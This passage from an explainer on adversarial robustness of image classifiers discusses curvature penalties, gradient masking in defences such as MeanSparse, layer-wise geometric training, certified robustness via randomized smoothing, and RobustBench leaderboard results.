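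Qin and colleagues proved a more general version of this. If the loss is roughly quadratic near a correctly classified input, a small γ also limits how much the loss changes along its gradient. So the apparent paradox arises partly because "linear" refers to the score in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument but to the loss in the penalties. This also means that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' conclusion goes further than their experiment supports, since the penalty may have made networks robust by straightening the scores, making them less steep, or both. To separate these effects, one would have to penalise the curvature of the lead itself while holding its size and slope fixed.

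### When training hides the boundary

In the hidden cliff, the slope at the input is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in, even though the boundary is only 0.11 away. Training can produce this shape because the loss on attacked images falls if the boundary moves away from the input or if the attack fails to find a boundary that is still close.

Qin and colleagues showed this by adversarially training the same network design on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different strengths.

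| Attack steps during training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

With one or two steps, γ was around 10, so the gradient predicted the nearby loss very poorly. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. Replacing adversarial training with a penalty on γ alone reached 44.5% with only two steps. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to keep low-compute adversarial training from collapsing in this way.

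Comparing weak and strong attacks is therefore a useful check. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 with changes of up to 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under the one-step method and 0.2% under 20 steps. After further training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The network is more robust after this training, and an attacker gains little from taking more steps because the first gradient already gives a good direction for the attack.

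If the gradient is useless everywhere, taking more gradient steps may not strengthen an attack. A tester can then use attacks that need only the network's scores, or try adversarial examples made for another network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their penalised WideResNet with an attack that estimates the gradient from the scores. Accuracy was 44.5% under this attack and 41.1% under 100 gradient steps, so the penalty had apparently not hidden the gradient.

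Other defences did worse. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 0.26% for one that regularises the Jacobian, the matrix of the scores' slopes, and 1.35% for one based on the data manifold. A third defence keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the scores jump. Its robust accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under repeated random searches. The leaderboard doesn't record why each defence failed, so hidden gradients may not explain all of these cases.

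Blocked gradients probably explain a recent gain in robustness. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to an adversarially trained network that removes small variations of the network's internal values around their mean. The operation has zero slope wherever it removes a variation, so a gradient attack receives no signal through it there. Testers got around this by computing gradients with a smooth substitute for the operation.

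| Images | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the stronger test lowered the result by more than the apparent gain. The last row comes from RobustBench's separate list for CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 classes.

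### Pulling the classes apart inside a network

Another way to change a network's geometry is to control how its hidden layers arrange the data. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train one layer at a time and freeze each layer before moving on to the next. For each layer, they add up the squared distances between the internal representations of inputs from different classes, d_F, and of inputs from the same class, d_B. The layer's loss is

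$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right| + \beta\, L$$

Here α is a target ratio, L is the classification loss of a temporary output layer with fixed random weights, and β sets the importance of L. The first term controls how compact and how far apart the classes are, and the second keeps the representation useful for classification.

The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 smooth units and were tested on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. Their accuracy was similar to that of ordinarily trained networks, but it fell more slowly as the one-step attack or Gaussian noise grew stronger. Classifiers that used the deeper layers were more robust than those that used the first.

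These tests can't show that the boundary moved away from the images. The ordinary ResNet-18 kept 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack, but more steps would have reduced that to almost zero. Random noise mostly moves an image parallel to the boundary. The smooth units that Ren and colleagues use also flatten out for large inputs, which can weaken the gradient that the attack uses.

The loss does not rule out the same problem, because it measures distances between the representations of training images but not how quickly a representation changes as the image changes. A small change to an image can therefore move its representation from one class to another, even when the two classes are far apart in a hidden layer. On RobustBench, a defence based on clustering has a robust accuracy of 0.00%, and one that restricts the hidden space has 0.28%. Those methods differ from this one, but their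 results are a reason to test it with AutoAttack.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of weak attacks by providing a proof of robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier from any classifier f. To classify an image x, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

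With two classes, the proof is short. Suppose f assigns a share p of the noisy copies to class A, and p is more than one half. An attacker now moves the image by δ, and we want to know how small A's share could become for any possible f. Some points are more likely to occur as noisy copies of the moved image than of the original. At the point x + v, the ratio of the two probability densities is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot v}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

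The ratio depends only on how far v extends in the direction of δ. In the worst case, region A contains the points where the ratio is lowest, which is everything on the near side of a flat surface at right angles to δ. Since A has a share p of the original noise, the surface must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving the image by δ brings it closer to the surface by ‖δ‖, so A's share falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

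A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which means as long as

$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

No attack on the new classifier can succeed within this radius, whatever the shape of f's boundary. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression as an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy copy to an error of f, whereas for the vote it is a guaranteed minimum. Stability under random noise therefore protects the vote against chosen changes, but not f, which may still have errors very close to the image.

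The guaranteed radius is small compared with the length of the noise because of the √d ratio. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 97. To guarantee a radius of only 0.5, f has to classify 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images. They used a ResNet-50, which classifies about 76% of photographs correctly after ordinary training.

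| Guaranteed radius | Noise level σ | Share correct with this guarantee | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph, alters each value by about a third of a brightness step. The limit of 4/255 per value allows changes about 12 times as long, so the 49% here is not comparable with Qin and colleagues' 47%. One can only estimate p by sampling, so each guarantee has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Computing each one took 100,000 noisy copies of the photograph and 110 seconds.

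*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing as evening out jagged parts of the decision boundary. Smoothing would help if thin spikes of a wrong class reached towards the images. But Cohen and colleagues showed that if f is linear, the vote gives the same answers as f, so smoothing can't move a flat boundary that is already too close. In that case, any improvement has to come from training f to withstand strong noise.

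### The best robust accuracy so far

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, measured against attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The network that achieved it is a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, and it classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly. An ordinary WideResNet scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

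For ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255. *MeanSparse* reports 62.12%, up from a previous record of 59.56%, but 59.56% is the safer figure because the paper's gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 disappeared under a stronger test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks date from 2024 or earlier, so newer networks that aren't on it may do better.

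Much of the progress since the two penalties has come from more data and larger networks. RobustBench lists two networks of the same large design from one 2020 study. The one trained only on CIFAR-10 images has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one also trained on extra data has 65.87%. This difference supports the view that robust rules exist for these images but take more data to learn.

Making a network robust also still lowers its accuracy, particularly on ImageNet. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs. The ten most robust averaged 77.9%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary network.
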